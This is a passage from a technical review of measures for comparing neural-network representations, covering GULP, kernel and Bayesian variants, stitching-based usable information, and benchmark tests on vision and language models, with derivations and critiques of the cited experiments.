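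f(u) = Σᵢ cᵢ k(u, φ(xᵢ)).

Let G be the Gram matrix, whose entries are the kernel values k(φ(xᵢ), φ(xⱼ)) for all pairs of inputs. The predictions on the training inputs are Gc, and the penalty is cᵀGc. Minimising

(1/n)‖z − Gc‖² + λcᵀGc

gives c = (G + nλI)⁻¹z, so the smoother matrix is

K = G(G + nλI)⁻¹.

The layer affects K only through G. Any map T with k(Tu, Tv) = k(u, v) leaves G, and therefore every prediction, unchanged.

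Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur define the Uniform Kernel Prober (UKP) in the same way as GULP, but with kernel ridge readouts in place of ridge readouts. Their estimate from a sample is the Frobenius norm

‖G_φ(G_φ + nλI)⁻¹ − G_ψ(G_ψ + nλI)⁻¹‖,

which again measures an average disagreement rather than the largest one, because their proof repeats the faulty step in GULP's. With the linear kernel k(u, v) = uᵀv, the Gram matrix is XXᵀ and the formula gives GULP, provided we center and normalise the layers first.

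To find out when the distance is zero, we can solve the formula for K and recover the Gram matrix:

G = nλK(I − K)⁻¹.

Two layers with the same smoother therefore have the same Gram matrix. For a whole distribution of inputs, Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur prove the corresponding result that the distance is zero exactly when k(φ(x), φ(x′)) = k(ψ(x), ψ(x′)) for almost every pair of inputs.

Choosing a kernel thus means choosing an invariance:

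| Kernel | k(u, v) | Transformations it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | uᵀv | Rotations and reflections |
| Gaussian | exp(−‖u − v‖²/2h) | Rotations, reflections and constant shifts |
| Laplace | exp(−‖u − v‖₁/h) | Reordering units, flipping their signs and constant shifts |
| Squared linear | (uᵀv)² | Rotations, reflections and a separate sign flip for each input |

Here ‖u − v‖₁ is the sum, over units, of the absolute differences between u and v. (Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur square this sum, but the result is not a valid kernel for layers with more than one unit.) The Laplace kernel gives a nonlinear reader that, like the L1 reader, is sensitive to rotations.

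A nonlinear reader can also lose information that a linear reader can decode. Suppose one layer's only unit gives +1 for dogs and −1 for trucks, and another layer's only unit gives +1 for everything. With the squared linear kernel, every entry of both Gram matrices is 1, so the distance between the layers is zero.

Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur also state, too strongly, that the distance must change if either layer undergoes a map that the kernel does not ignore. If two identical layers undergo the same stretch, they remain identical and the distance stays zero.

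Their main example of choosing a kernel has a more serious problem. They suggest a Gaussian kernel for image tasks in which rotating the photograph should not affect the answer, and expect it to separate networks whose features are unaffected by such rotations from other networks. But the Gaussian kernel is unchanged by rotations of the activation space, which have no general connection with rotations of a photograph. The linear kernel is unchanged by the same rotations, so GULP would have the supposed advantage too. A more direct test would be to rotate the photographs and measure how much a network's activations change.

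The kernel also determines more than the invariance group. Apart from shifts and overall scale, which GULP removes in advance, the same pairs of layers count as identical under the linear and Gaussian kernels, but the distances between other pairs can differ widely. Suppose we give the invented layer a third unit that separates "dog by day" and "truck at night" from the other two photographs. With a linear kernel, the GULP distance between the old and new layers approaches 1 as the penalty goes to zero, because no linear readout from the old layer can make this distinction. With a Gaussian kernel, the distance approaches zero, because a nonlinear readout can make the distinction from the first two units.

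With a small enough penalty, however, the Gaussian reader can fit any targets on a finite sample if no two inputs have the same activations. The estimated distance between any two such layers then approaches zero, just as CCA similarity approaches 1 for very wide layers. When the bandwidth h is very small, every Gram matrix is close to the identity, and when h is very large, the Gaussian kernel is close to a linear one plus a constant. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur argue that an exploratory comparison does not require tuning h, since every value gives the same invariance. The invariance is indeed the same, but the distances still depend on h.

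In experiments on 35 networks trained on ImageNet, UKP with a Gaussian kernel grouped networks by architecture, placing ResNets and the closely related RegNets together, well apart from MobileNets and ConvNeXts. UKP also had a nearly linear relationship with CKA when both used the same Gaussian kernel. So for these networks, using a distance (UKP) instead of a normalised similarity (CKA) made little difference when the kernel was the same.

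### Telling two networks apart by a random readout

The comparisons above fit a readout to a target. *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations* (Schütt, 2024) instead starts with untrained readouts. It uses a prior distribution to describe which weights are plausible before we see data, and draws each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero. If X has one row per image, the outputs Xβ of a readout with random weights β have a Gaussian distribution with covariance proportional to XXᵀ, so images with similar activations tend to get similar outputs.

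Schütt scales this covariance to an average variance of 1 per image and mixes in independent noise:

y ~ N(0, (1 − a) nXXᵀ/tr(XXᵀ) + aI),

where a, between 0 and 1, is the share of noise. The distance between two networks is the distance between their distributions of y. One option is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Imagine that someone picks one of the two networks by a coin flip, draws a random readout and shows us its noisy outputs. With a total variation distance of D, the best possible guess about which network it was is right with probability (1 + D)/2. The other option, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is the square root of the information, in bits, that the outputs give about the choice of network. Neither distance has a closed formula for Gaussian distributions, so Schütt estimates them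 from 10,000 draws per network.

More images make the networks easier to tell apart, and with a fixed share of noise almost all distances would approach 1. Schütt therefore sets a = bn/(1 + bn) with b = 1/100, so that 100 images give a = 0.5. The justification is that a fixed number of measurements, spread over more images, leaves more noise per image. In terms of ridge regression, the choice has a simple meaning. If we scale a layer so that its average squared activation length is 1, the best prediction after seeing targets z is

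XXᵀ(XXᵀ + bnI)⁻¹z,

which is the ridge prediction with λ = b. Schütt's rule thus keeps the ridge penalty at 0.01 for any number of images.

With four photographs and this value of b, the total variation distance between the invented layer and its stretched copy is about 0.23. A single random readout would let us guess correctly which layer it came from about 61.5% of the time.

Here each layer generates its own tasks, and the distance compares the two collections, whereas CKA and GULP use tasks drawn from a distribution that is independent of both layers. The prior takes the place of the penalty in the general rule. A Gaussian prior has no preferred direction, so rotating or reflecting a layer does not change the distribution of outputs. A prior corresponding to the L1 penalty would make the distance sensitive to rotations.

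Schütt's distance is zero exactly when the two matrices XXᵀ, each divided by its trace, are equal. It therefore ignores rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but not constant shifts. Adding the same vector to all activations adds the same random number to all outputs of a readout, which increases the covariance between every pair of images. Schütt presents the measure as stricter than CKA for this reason. The extra strictness is useful only if the intended reader has no intercept, because an intercept could cancel the shift. The strictness may also have a large effect for layers whose activations are never negative, because their average activation can be large and take up much of the normalised variance.

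Schütt applied the method to three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 200 photographs from the MS COCO dataset. Successive layers of each network were similar, so each network traced a fairly smooth path through the space of representations. AlexNet took a direct path from the input to its class outputs. ResNet-18 made a detour in its first few operations, then stayed close to AlexNet's path through the convolutional layers and diverged from it again at the end.

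The representations in the third network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, fell into three clusters. The first five blocks formed one cluster, close to the region where AlexNet and ResNet-18 had similar representations. The next five formed a second cluster, further from the other two networks, and the last two formed a third, further still. All twelve blocks have the same internal design, so the clusters must result from training rather than from the architecture.

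A second experiment compared 25 layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 on 100 random samples of images. The total variation and Jensen–Shannon distances had a correlation of 0.9998, and Schütt recommends total variation because it is easier to estimate. Among the older measures, the angle whose cosine is CKA agreed most closely with the new distances, and two forms of RSA agreed least.

With samples of 100 images, the median standard deviation across samples was 0.009 for total variation, 0.016 for CKA and 0.070 for correlation-based RSA. With 25 images, total variation had no advantage over CKA (0.029 against 0.027). Schütt warns that these figures depend on the average distance, which differs between measures. The new distances are generally larger than the old ones, and a distance close to its maximum of 1 has little room to vary.

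The number of operations the method needs grows with the cube of the number of images, which limits it to a few thousand images. In a later conference abstract with the same title, Schütt (2025) also applied the method to brain scans and again found broad agreement with existing measures.

### Usable information and stitching

Almudévar and Ortega make the reader part of the definition of information. Ordinary mutual information counts everything that a representation Z reveals about a target Y, however hard it is to extract. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, counts only what predictors in a family V can extract. Let H_V(Y | Z) be the lowest average log loss of any predictor in V that reads Z, and H_V(Y | ∅) the lowest loss without access to Z. The usable information is the difference:

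I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

The invented layer, for example, determines whether a photograph belongs to the pair "dog by day, truck at night", so an unrestricted predictor can extract one bit about this target. A linear classifier extracts none, because the best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half.

We can define conditional usable information in the same way, as the further drop in loss when we add Z₂ to the inputs of a predictor that already uses Z₁. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task Y under V if neither adds any usable information about Y to the other.

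They connect this definition to stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a trained connecting map into the later layers of another. Let h₂ be the later layers of network 2, let L₂ be the loss when they receive their usual input Z₂, and let L₁₂ be the lowest loss when they receive Z₁ through an allowed map. Take V to be the family that contains h₂ and all its combinations with an allowed map. With Z₁ alone, the lowest loss is L₁₂. With both representations, it is the smaller of L₂ and L₁₂, because no predictor in this family combines the two. The conditional usable information is therefore

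I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = L₁₂ − min(L₂, L₁₂) = max(0, L₁₂ − L₂).

This equals the loss that stitching adds, so training a connecting map to minimise the classification loss estimates how much usable information Z₂ has that Z₁ lacks.

A single connecting map tests only one direction. A layer's input can always be stitched perfectly to its output, because the layer itself can serve as the map, but stitching the output back to the input fails if the layer discards information needed for the task. Almudévar and Ortega therefore train a map in each direction, divide each stitched network's accuracy by the accuracy of the network that supplied the later layers, and use the smaller ratio as the score.

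Perfect stitching in both directions does not prove that two representations contain the same information, although Almudévar and Ortega state that it does if the later layers are optimal and the connecting maps are unrestricted. They show that Z₁ allows as low a loss as Z₂, and conclude from this that Z₂ adds nothing to Z₁.

Suppose two networks answer a balanced yes-or-no question about photographs. Each gets a random tenth of them wrong, independently of the other, and each network's representation is just its answer. Stitching either representation into the other network gives a perfect score, because both have the same loss. But the networks disagree on 18% of the photographs, and their two answers together give 0.21 bits more information about the label than either answer alone. Stitching scores compare how well two representations support a task, whereas GULP compares the predictions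 themselves and would reflect this disagreement.

### Fine and coarse tasks

Almudévar and Ortega show that if two representations are similar on a task Y, they are also similar on every coarser task Y′ = g(Y). For example, Y might label a dog's breed, while Y′ labels every breed "dog". If Z₂ adds no information about Y once we know Z₁, it cannot add any about Y′, because Y′ is a function of Y. Their guarantee for networks that pass the reconstruction test is the special case where Y is the input itself.

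This argument is sound for ordinary information, but the version for stitching again infers too much from equal losses. Suppose two networks each misclassify one photograph in five, but one confuses oaks with maples and the other confuses oaks with buses. If the later layers of both spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, the networks have the same loss on the fine task. The second network is worse at the coarser task of telling trees from vehicles, and a restricted connecting map may be unable to correct its errors.

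Almudévar and Ortega tested their claims on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, trained on six datasets ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. To relate representations, they used linear maps for fully connected networks and the equivalent map at each image position for convolutional networks. They report 12,459 comparisons between layers. Based on their layer counts, this total counts every pair in both orders and includes 353 comparisons of a layer with itself, which leaves 6,053 distinct pairs of different layers.

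The difference between the two stitching directions was most often close to zero but had a wide spread, which supports testing both. They tested the granularity result on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 superclasses. They kept the networks fixed and trained new linear classifiers for the superclasses. The stitching score was almost always at least as high for the superclasses as for the original classes. They attribute the rare exceptions, all among highly similar pairs, to noise in training the maps, but some might be real, given the gap in the proof.

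They also measure similarity without a task, by predicting one representation from the other. The score is the share of Z₂'s variance that the best allowed map from Z₁ explains. They compute it in both directions and again take the smaller value. For the invented layer and its stretched copy, the score is 0.8 if the map must be a rotation or reflection, 0.9 if it may also rescale all units by a common factor, and 1 if any linear map is allowed.

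Enlarging the family of maps can never lower the score, because the best map from the original family is still available. Almudévar and Ortega confirmed this for every pair of layers, but since it follows from the definition, their result mainly shows that their fitting procedure worked.

On the fully connected networks, they compared this score with three older measures, using rotations, reflections and a common rescaling as the allowed maps. The score explained 93.7% of the variance in CKA, 91.2% in RSA and 65.0% in SVCCA, and they conclude that these measures serve as proxies for usable information. For centered layers, however, the score with these maps is

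‖XᵀY‖∗² / (‖X‖² ‖Y‖²),

the square of the normalised Procrustes similarity. The experiment therefore shows that CKA and Procrustes similarity agree closely on these networks, although they can differ greatly in principle. Almudévar and Ortega suggest that SVCCA did worse because it discards low-variance directions. It also ignores stretches among the directions it keeps, so unrestricted linear maps might have been a fairer comparison.

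They also checked whether a high score, computed without a task, predicts successful stitching. If an allowed map turns Z₁ into Z₂ exactly, it can serve as the connecting map, and stitching must succeed on every task. In the experiments, the probability that stitching preserved more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1 as the score approached 1. Many pairs with low scores also stitched well, which we would expect if the networks share the information needed for the task but differ in other details. All the networks were supervised image classifiers, and none was a Transformer.

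## Experiments with chosen readout tasks

GULP, CKA and CCA describe how two readouts' predictions compare on average over random tasks. Several groups have checked such measures against particular tasks. They usually compute a distance for every pair in a collection of networks, train a readout on each network for the same task, and measure how far apart each pair's predictions are. They then compare the distances with the prediction gaps using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

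### Random labels on ImageNet

Boix-Adserà and colleagues compared the last hidden layers of 37 networks trained on ImageNet, which form 666 pairs, using distances estimated from 10,000 images. They then gave each of 5,000 images an independent random label from a standard Gaussian and fitted a ridge readout from each network to these labels. For each pair of networks, they measured the mean squared difference between the two readouts' predictions on 3,000 test images. Averaged over ten trials, the rank correlation with this difference was always highest for GULP with the same λ as the readout. It was higher than for CKA, CCA and a variant of CCA that weights some canonical directions more than others.

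Theory nearly guarantees this result. Independent Gaussian labels are isotropic tasks, and over such tasks the squared gap between two ridge readouts fitted to n images averages d²/n per image, where d is the GULP distance. Apart from errors in estimating the covariance matrices, this holds for new images as well as training images, so the expected squared gap here is d²/5,000. A single random labelling will also come close to this average if the two readouts differ in many directions. The experiment confirms that the estimated distances carry over to test images, but it is weak support for the conclusion that GULP remains meaningful for a single task, since most tasks of interest are not random.

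Boix-Adserà and colleagues also present the test as evidence that GULP captures generalisation. But random labels are unrelated to the images, so the best prediction for every image is zero, and two readouts fitted to the whole distribution would agree perfectly. The gaps between readouts in this experiment come entirely from fitting noise and would shrink towards zero with more training images.

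CKA and CCA were also at a disadvantage because they ignore the size of the predictions. As λ approaches zero, d² becomes p + q − 2Σρᵢ² for layers with p and q units. Two layers of 4,096 units with a mean squared CCA of 0.8 then have d² ≈ 1,638, while two unrelated layers of 400 units have d² = 800. The layers in the experiment had between 400 and 4,096 units, so the number of units alone might have predicted much of the order.

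When λ is large, the participation ratios R₁ and R₂ of the two layers play a similar role:

λ²d² ≈ 1/R₁ + 1/R₂ − 2 CKA/√(R₁R₂).

For two layers with participation ratios of 2 and a CKA of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1. For two unrelated layers with participation ratios of 100, it is only 0.02, because both readouts predict values close to zero. Boix-Adserà and colleagues did not test the number of units or the participation ratio as predictors, so it is unclear how much of GULP's lead came from the size of the predictions.

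### Predicting age from faces

In a second experiment, Boix-Adserà and colleagues used real labels. They gave the same 37 networks photographs from UTKFace, a collection of faces labelled with age. They again used 10,000 images to compute the distances, 5,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. They ran only one trial because the labels were no longer random.

For readouts with λ = 1 or λ = 10⁻⁶, GULP with the same λ predicted the gaps much better than the older measures did. For readouts with λ = 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴, GULP with λ = 10⁻² did about as well as CKA and Procrustes distance. The best λ for GULP was therefore close, but not always equal, to the readout's λ. We would expect this of a single structured task, because its gap depends on how the ages align with the directions in which the two layers differ.

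GULP thus had a clear advantage only at the two extreme penalties, where the size of the predictions can matter most. At λ = 1, a ridge readout recovers only 9% of a target that lies along a direction with a tenth of the layer's variance. The tie with Procrustes distance at intermediate penalties is consistent with another result in the same paper, which found a surprising, nearly linear relationship between the two distances across pairs of ImageNet networks at some intermediate values of λ. The likely explanation is that, when two layers share their principal directions, Procrustes distance compares readouts that recover a target in proportion to √v along a direction of variance v. This is between the v of CKA and the constant 1 of CCA, and ridge regression at intermediate penalties also falls between the two.

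The age test is better evidence than the random labels, but it covers only one task. The 666 pairs also come from only 37 networks, so a single unusual network affects 36 pairs.

### Logistic readouts

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then replaced the ridge readouts with logistic regression and labeled each ImageNet image 0 or 1 with equal probability. GULP no longer predicted the outcome better than the older measures. They conclude that GULP does not extend to logistic prediction and suggest deriving a separate distance for logistic readouts, which would have no closed form.

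The experiment may not support that conclusion. The paper reports computing test accuracy, but the caption of its plot refers to differences in predictions. If accuracy was the outcome, every network had an expected accuracy of 50%, because nothing in an image can predict a coin flip. The differences between networks would then be noise, which no distance could have predicted.

If the outcome was the difference in predictions, how well GULP works depends on the penalty. A logistic readout's loss is almost quadratic when its outputs are small. With targets of ±1 and a penalty of λ‖w‖², its outputs are then about twice those of a ridge readout with a penalty of 8λ‖w‖². GULP should therefore work well for strongly penalised logistic readouts on random labels, but it could fail with weak penalties, which allow large outputs.

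### Kernel readouts on handwritten digits

Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur ran a similar test of UKP, their version of GULP for kernel ridge readouts. They trained 50 fully connected networks, with 1 to 10 hidden layers and widths from 200 to 900, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used 5,000 images to estimate the UKP distances between the networks' last hidden layers. They then fitted kernel ridge readouts to standard Gaussian labels on 5,000 images and measured the mean squared gap between each pair of readouts' predictions on 5,000 test images. They computed the rank correlation between the distances and these gaps, and averaged it over ten sets of labels.

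When the readouts used a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the UKP distance correlated strongly with the gaps, and most strongly when its own λ was also 0.01. CCA and linear CKA did much worse, and GULP's results varied erratically with its penalty. But CKA with the same Gaussian kernel did about as well as UKP, so most of UKP's advantage over linear CKA came from the kernel.

The labels were again isotropic, so the expected gap was proportional to the squared distance. This makes the results for other settings puzzling. With λ = 1 and the same bandwidth, the correlation for UKP was only moderate. When the bandwidth was 1, no measure behaved consistently at either penalty. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur suggest that more images might help. The particular labels used probably don't explain the results, because the error bars were too small to see and 30 sets of labels gave similar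 results. Their main text describes the conclusions from all the settings as qualitatively similar, which overstates the success of the test.

### Maps of architectures and of training

Much of the remaining evidence for GULP comes from maps that place similar networks close together, with no readout task. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained 400 fully connected networks on MNIST, four for each combination of ten widths and ten depths. The map changed with λ:

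- At λ = 10⁻⁶, the networks were arranged largely by the rank of their representation matrices, with wide, shallow networks furthest from the rest.
- At λ = 10⁻², networks of the same depth formed groups, and within a group the wider networks were more alike.
- At λ = 1, the map resembled the one made with CKA.

For networks trained on ImageNet, every measure separated a group of ResNets and RegNets from EfficientNets and ConvNeXts, and GULP with λ = 1 separated them best. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur interpret similar clusters under UKP as a sign that it captures relevant differences in predictive performance. But neither experiment measured predictions, and networks can cluster for reasons largely unrelated to what they have learned.

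Boix-Adserà and colleagues repeated the comparison with 32 ImageNet architectures at random initial weights, using ten sets of weights for each. ResNets, EfficientNets and ConvNeXts again formed separate clusters under CKA, Procrustes distance and GULP, so at least some of the clustering must come from the design of the layers. With a large λ, the participation ratio could produce clusters on its own if it differed systematically between architectures.

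The clusters also depend on which networks are in the collection. Ciernik and colleagues, in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), compared 64 vision models with linear CKA. They found that the models clustered mainly by training objective, such as classifying images or matching images to text, with no obvious clusters by architecture or size. This is consistent with the GULP result because the networks in that experiment were all image classifiers, so architecture was one of the main ways they differed.

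The two groups also reached different conclusions about how much the choice of inputs matters. Boix-Adserà and colleagues fed digits and faces to their ImageNet networks, found the same architecture clusters, and concluded that GULP does not depend strongly on the inputs. Ciernik and colleagues compared the CKA values of all pairs of models across 23 datasets. The average correlation between two datasets was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), and datasets of medical images and aircraft photographs correlated poorly with almost all the others. Both findings can hold because changing the inputs can alter many individual similarities without changing the coarse clusters.

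In a last experiment with GULP, Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained 16 copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and tracked the average distance between them on 3,000 images. With large λ, the distance fell smoothly during training. With small λ, differences stood out around the middle of training, while the older measures changed little or briefly increased. Boix-Adserà and colleagues interpret the smooth fall as evidence that GULP with large λ captures intrinsic properties of the representations rather than accidents of random initialization. But the fall may have another explanation. If CKA hardly changed while the GULP distance fell, the approximation for large λ implies that the participation ratios rose. The networks would then have spread their variance over more directions, making the predictions smaller, without becoming much more alike.

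### Language tasks and the weighting of tasks

Two years before GULP, Leszczynski, May and colleagues tested a closely related measure on real language tasks in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020). They trained word embeddings, which assign a fixed list of numbers to each word, with three algorithms on copies of Wikipedia from 2017 and 2018. They used six embedding sizes from 25 to 800 dimensions and compressed the numbers to six levels of precision from 1 to 32 bits. For each combination, they trained one model on the 2017 embedding and one on the 2018 embedding, then counted how often the two models made different predictions on held-out text.

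Their measure, eigenspace instability, is an average over tasks for least-squares readouts. With K_X and K_Y as the smoother matrices and K_z as the covariance of the labels across words, it equals

Tr((K_X − K_Y)²K_z)/Tr(K_z).

They built K_z from the two largest embeddings and weighted high-variance directions more heavily, so the tasks were not isotropic. A direction with twice the variance of another in the same embedding had eight times the weight in that embedding's contribution to K_z.

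The table gives the range of rank correlations with prediction disagreement over nine cases, one for each pairing of the three algorithms with three datasets. Two of the datasets were for classifying sentences and one was for finding names in text.

| Measure | Readout and tasks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenspace instability | Least squares, tasks weighted towards strong directions | 0.68 to 0.84 |
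| Eigenspace overlap, subtracted from 1 | Least squares, isotropic tasks, adjusted for dimension | 0.01 to 0.63 |
| ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖ | CKA readout, isotropic tasks, no normalisation | −0.40 to 0.56 |
| Average angle-based distance after Procrustes alignment | No exact equivalent | 0.16 to 0.70 |
| Share of nearest neighbours that differ | No equivalent | 0.74 to 0.92 |

The first two measures assume the same readout, so the large difference between them suggests that the weighting of tasks mattered greatly. Isotropic tasks would probably have done even worse without the adjustment for dimension. A larger embedding can fit more of a random label, so the expected gap on isotropic tasks tends to grow with dimension, whereas disagreement on the real tasks generally fell as embeddings grew.

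The comparison favours eigenspace instability in one respect, because Leszczynski and colleagues chose the strength of its weighting by the measure's average correlation with disagreement on validation data from the same group of tasks. Part of the correlation may also reflect size alone, since doubling an embedding's memory reduced disagreement by about 1.3 percentage points. In a second test, they controlled for memory by choosing among embeddings that used the same amount, picking the combination of dimension and precision that was most stable according to each measure. The choices based on eigenspace instability averaged between 0.28 and 1.42 percentage points more disagreement than the best available choice. They came closer to the best choice than those based on eigenspace overlap in seven of the nine cases.

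The theory behind eigenspace instability assumes linear readouts, but the measure also correlated with disagreement between the recurrent networks that found names, at 0.78 to 0.83. Comparing each word's five nearest neighbours in the two embeddings gave a higher correlation in six of the nine cases, although no theorem connects that comparison to readouts.

A more recent test for language models skips refitting. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) describes fitting a logistic or ridge readout on one model's representations, freezing its weights and applying it to another model's representations. Good performance on the second model shows that the same weights work for both. If the readout performs poorly, the second model may still contain the information, because rotating a representation can be enough to ruin a frozen readout. The test therefore suits models whose coordinates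 we have reason to expect to match, such as two versions fine-tuned from the same network.

### Accuracy on 23 image datasets

Ciernik and colleagues used a much larger set of real tasks, but compared accuracies instead of predictions. They trained linear classifiers on their 64 models for each of the 23 datasets, with three random seeds per dataset, and chose the penalty separately by validation. They then compared linear CKA with the absolute difference in test accuracy for all 2,016 pairs of models.

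The result depended on the dataset. On datasets of a single kind of subject, such as flowers or pets, pairs of models with higher CKA had much more similar accuracies. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs were highly accurate despite a low CKA. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs offer more contextual cues, so networks can succeed using different features. Correlations were also low for specialised images, such as medical scans and satellite photographs.

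Pairs with low CKA and similar accuracy don't contradict the decoding interpretation of CKA, because two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images can disagree on as many as 40% of them. Also, if the penalty is chosen separately for each model, the two classifiers in a pair may be regularized differently, whereas CKA assumes the same kind of readout for both.

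## Tests against the behaviour of whole models

GULP predicted the gaps between ridge readouts fairly well, but it was derived for that purpose. A harder test for any similarity measure is to predict outcomes that are not part of its definition, such as a whole network's accuracy on unusual inputs. Most of these tests use language models and image classifiers, and the first ones predate GULP.

### Sensitivity and specificity

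Ding and colleagues borrowed two requirements from statistical testing. A measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They tested linear CKA, Procrustes distance and three forms of CCA. The best of the three CCA forms was projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of a layer's activity.

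The specificity test compared copies of BERT, a Transformer language model from 2018, trained from different random initial weights. Such copies behave similarly, so the same layer in two copies should be close. Under PWCCA, however, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network. Under CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance was in between, and separated layers only when they were four or five apart.

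To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. A probe on the full layer was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows how much they had to delete before each distance measure exceeded its usual value between two copies of BERT.

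| Measure | Components deleted | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues attribute CKA's poor result to its dependence on the largest singular values. If the components left after deletion carry a share s of the variance, the squared Procrustes distance from the original layer is 2 − 2√s. CKA is the square root of their share of the sum of squared variances, to which weak directions contribute very little. Suppose one direction carries half of the variance and 100 others carry 0.5% each. Deleting all 100 gives a squared Procrustes distance of 0.59, but CKA is still 0.995.

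Ding and colleagues then turned these tests into benchmarks. For each one, they took a collection of representations and chose the most accurate as a reference. They computed the rank correlation between the other representations' distances from the reference and their differences from it in accuracy. These are the results for language models:

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
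|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | QNLI (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | SST-2 (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | SST-2 (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS (whole model) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Antonym stress test (whole model) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Numerical stress test (whole model) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

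A seed fixes the random choices in training. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. The whole models were trained on the MNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence implies another. The last three rows give results on sentences unlike that training data. One of these tests, HANS, includes pairs such as "the judge saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the judge", which contain the same words, but neither implies the other.

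The main argument for Procrustes distance is that it was never far behind the best measure. It averaged 0.58, slightly ahead of CKA at 0.56 and PWCCA at 0.54. On image classifiers, Procrustes distance and CKA did about equally well. Both correlated moderately with probe accuracy, but hardly at all with accuracy on corrupted images.

The HANS result is the most surprising, because the distances were computed from ordinary MNLI sentences but were still informative about HANS accuracy, which ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. It also weakens the first specificity test, because some of the differences between random seeds that PWCCA detected corresponded to real differences in behaviour.

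The high correlations in the first two rows are less informative because probe accuracy depends strongly on layer depth. Any measure that puts the layers in roughly the right order will therefore do well. All the benchmarks also compare accuracies, which can hide disagreements between individual predictions.

### GULP on the same language models

Boix-Adserà and colleagues repeated three of these benchmarks with GULP, using 3,857 MNLI inputs to compute the distances. They left out the benchmark that deletes principal components, although GULP with a small λ should do well on it. As λ approaches zero, d² approaches the number of deleted components, however little variance those components carried.

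In the benchmark that varied the layer, GULP with a large λ had the highest correlation with probe accuracy on QNLI, above CKA, and the results on SST-2 were similar. This may be because the random seed matters less with a large λ. In maps of the layers of ten BERT models, a small λ placed the early layers close together but the late layers of different models far apart. With a large λ, the layers of all ten models lined up in order of depth.

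The order was reversed on HANS, where GULP with a small λ, CCA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance had the highest correlations. This test used 50 of the 100 fine-tuned models. Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe the reference as the model with the lowest accuracy on HANS, whereas Ding and colleagues used the one with the highest. Unless this is a misprint, the two sets of correlations are not directly comparable.

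Boix-Adserà and colleagues credit GULP with being specific to random initialisation and sensitive to out-of-distribution accuracy, but it showed these properties at opposite ends of the range of λ, so no single λ was best for both. One plausible reason is that a direction with little variance on MNLI sentences can have much more on HANS sentences. GULP gives such directions almost full weight when λ is small and almost none when λ is large.

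This makes λ hard to choose when the representation feeds into the rest of a network rather than a ridge regression with a known penalty. Trying many values and reporting the best also favours GULP over measures with nothing to tune. A fairer test would choose λ on one set of models and evaluate it on another.

On the two stress tests, no measure correlated strongly with accuracy. Only GULP with λ above 0.01 had a statistically significant correlation, but the significance test assumes that the models are independent. The 100 models came from only ten pretraining runs, and Ding and colleagues had warned that this makes such p-values invalid.

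### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, made a much larger comparison. It tested 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (collections of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Nobody knows the true similarity of two representations, so *ReSi* used two substitutes for it.

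One way to test a similarity measure is to compare it with differences in the models' predictions. For each architecture and dataset, one study trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, which gives 45 pairs. It then correlated each measure with the pairs' differences in accuracy and, separately, with differences in their outputs for individual inputs.

The other substitute is how the models were made. In three tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five models, each group in a different way, and checked whether models in the same group were more similar than models in different groups. The groups differed in how many training labels were random, how much noise or other alteration was added to the training data, or how reliably a "shortcut", such as a coloured dot in the image, indicated the class. The sixth test checked whether similarity fell as two layers of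 a network got further apart.

No measure ranked first in every domain. CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two representations, was the best overall choice for images. Procrustes distance consistently ranked in the top half. The table gives results for one architecture and dataset in each domain: GraphSAGE on links between Flickr photographs, BERT on SST-2, and ResNet-18 on 100 classes of ImageNet.

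| Measure | Outputs: graph | Outputs: text | Outputs: images | Shortcut: graph | Shortcut: text | Shortcut: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GULP, λ = 0 | 0.38 | −0.30 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
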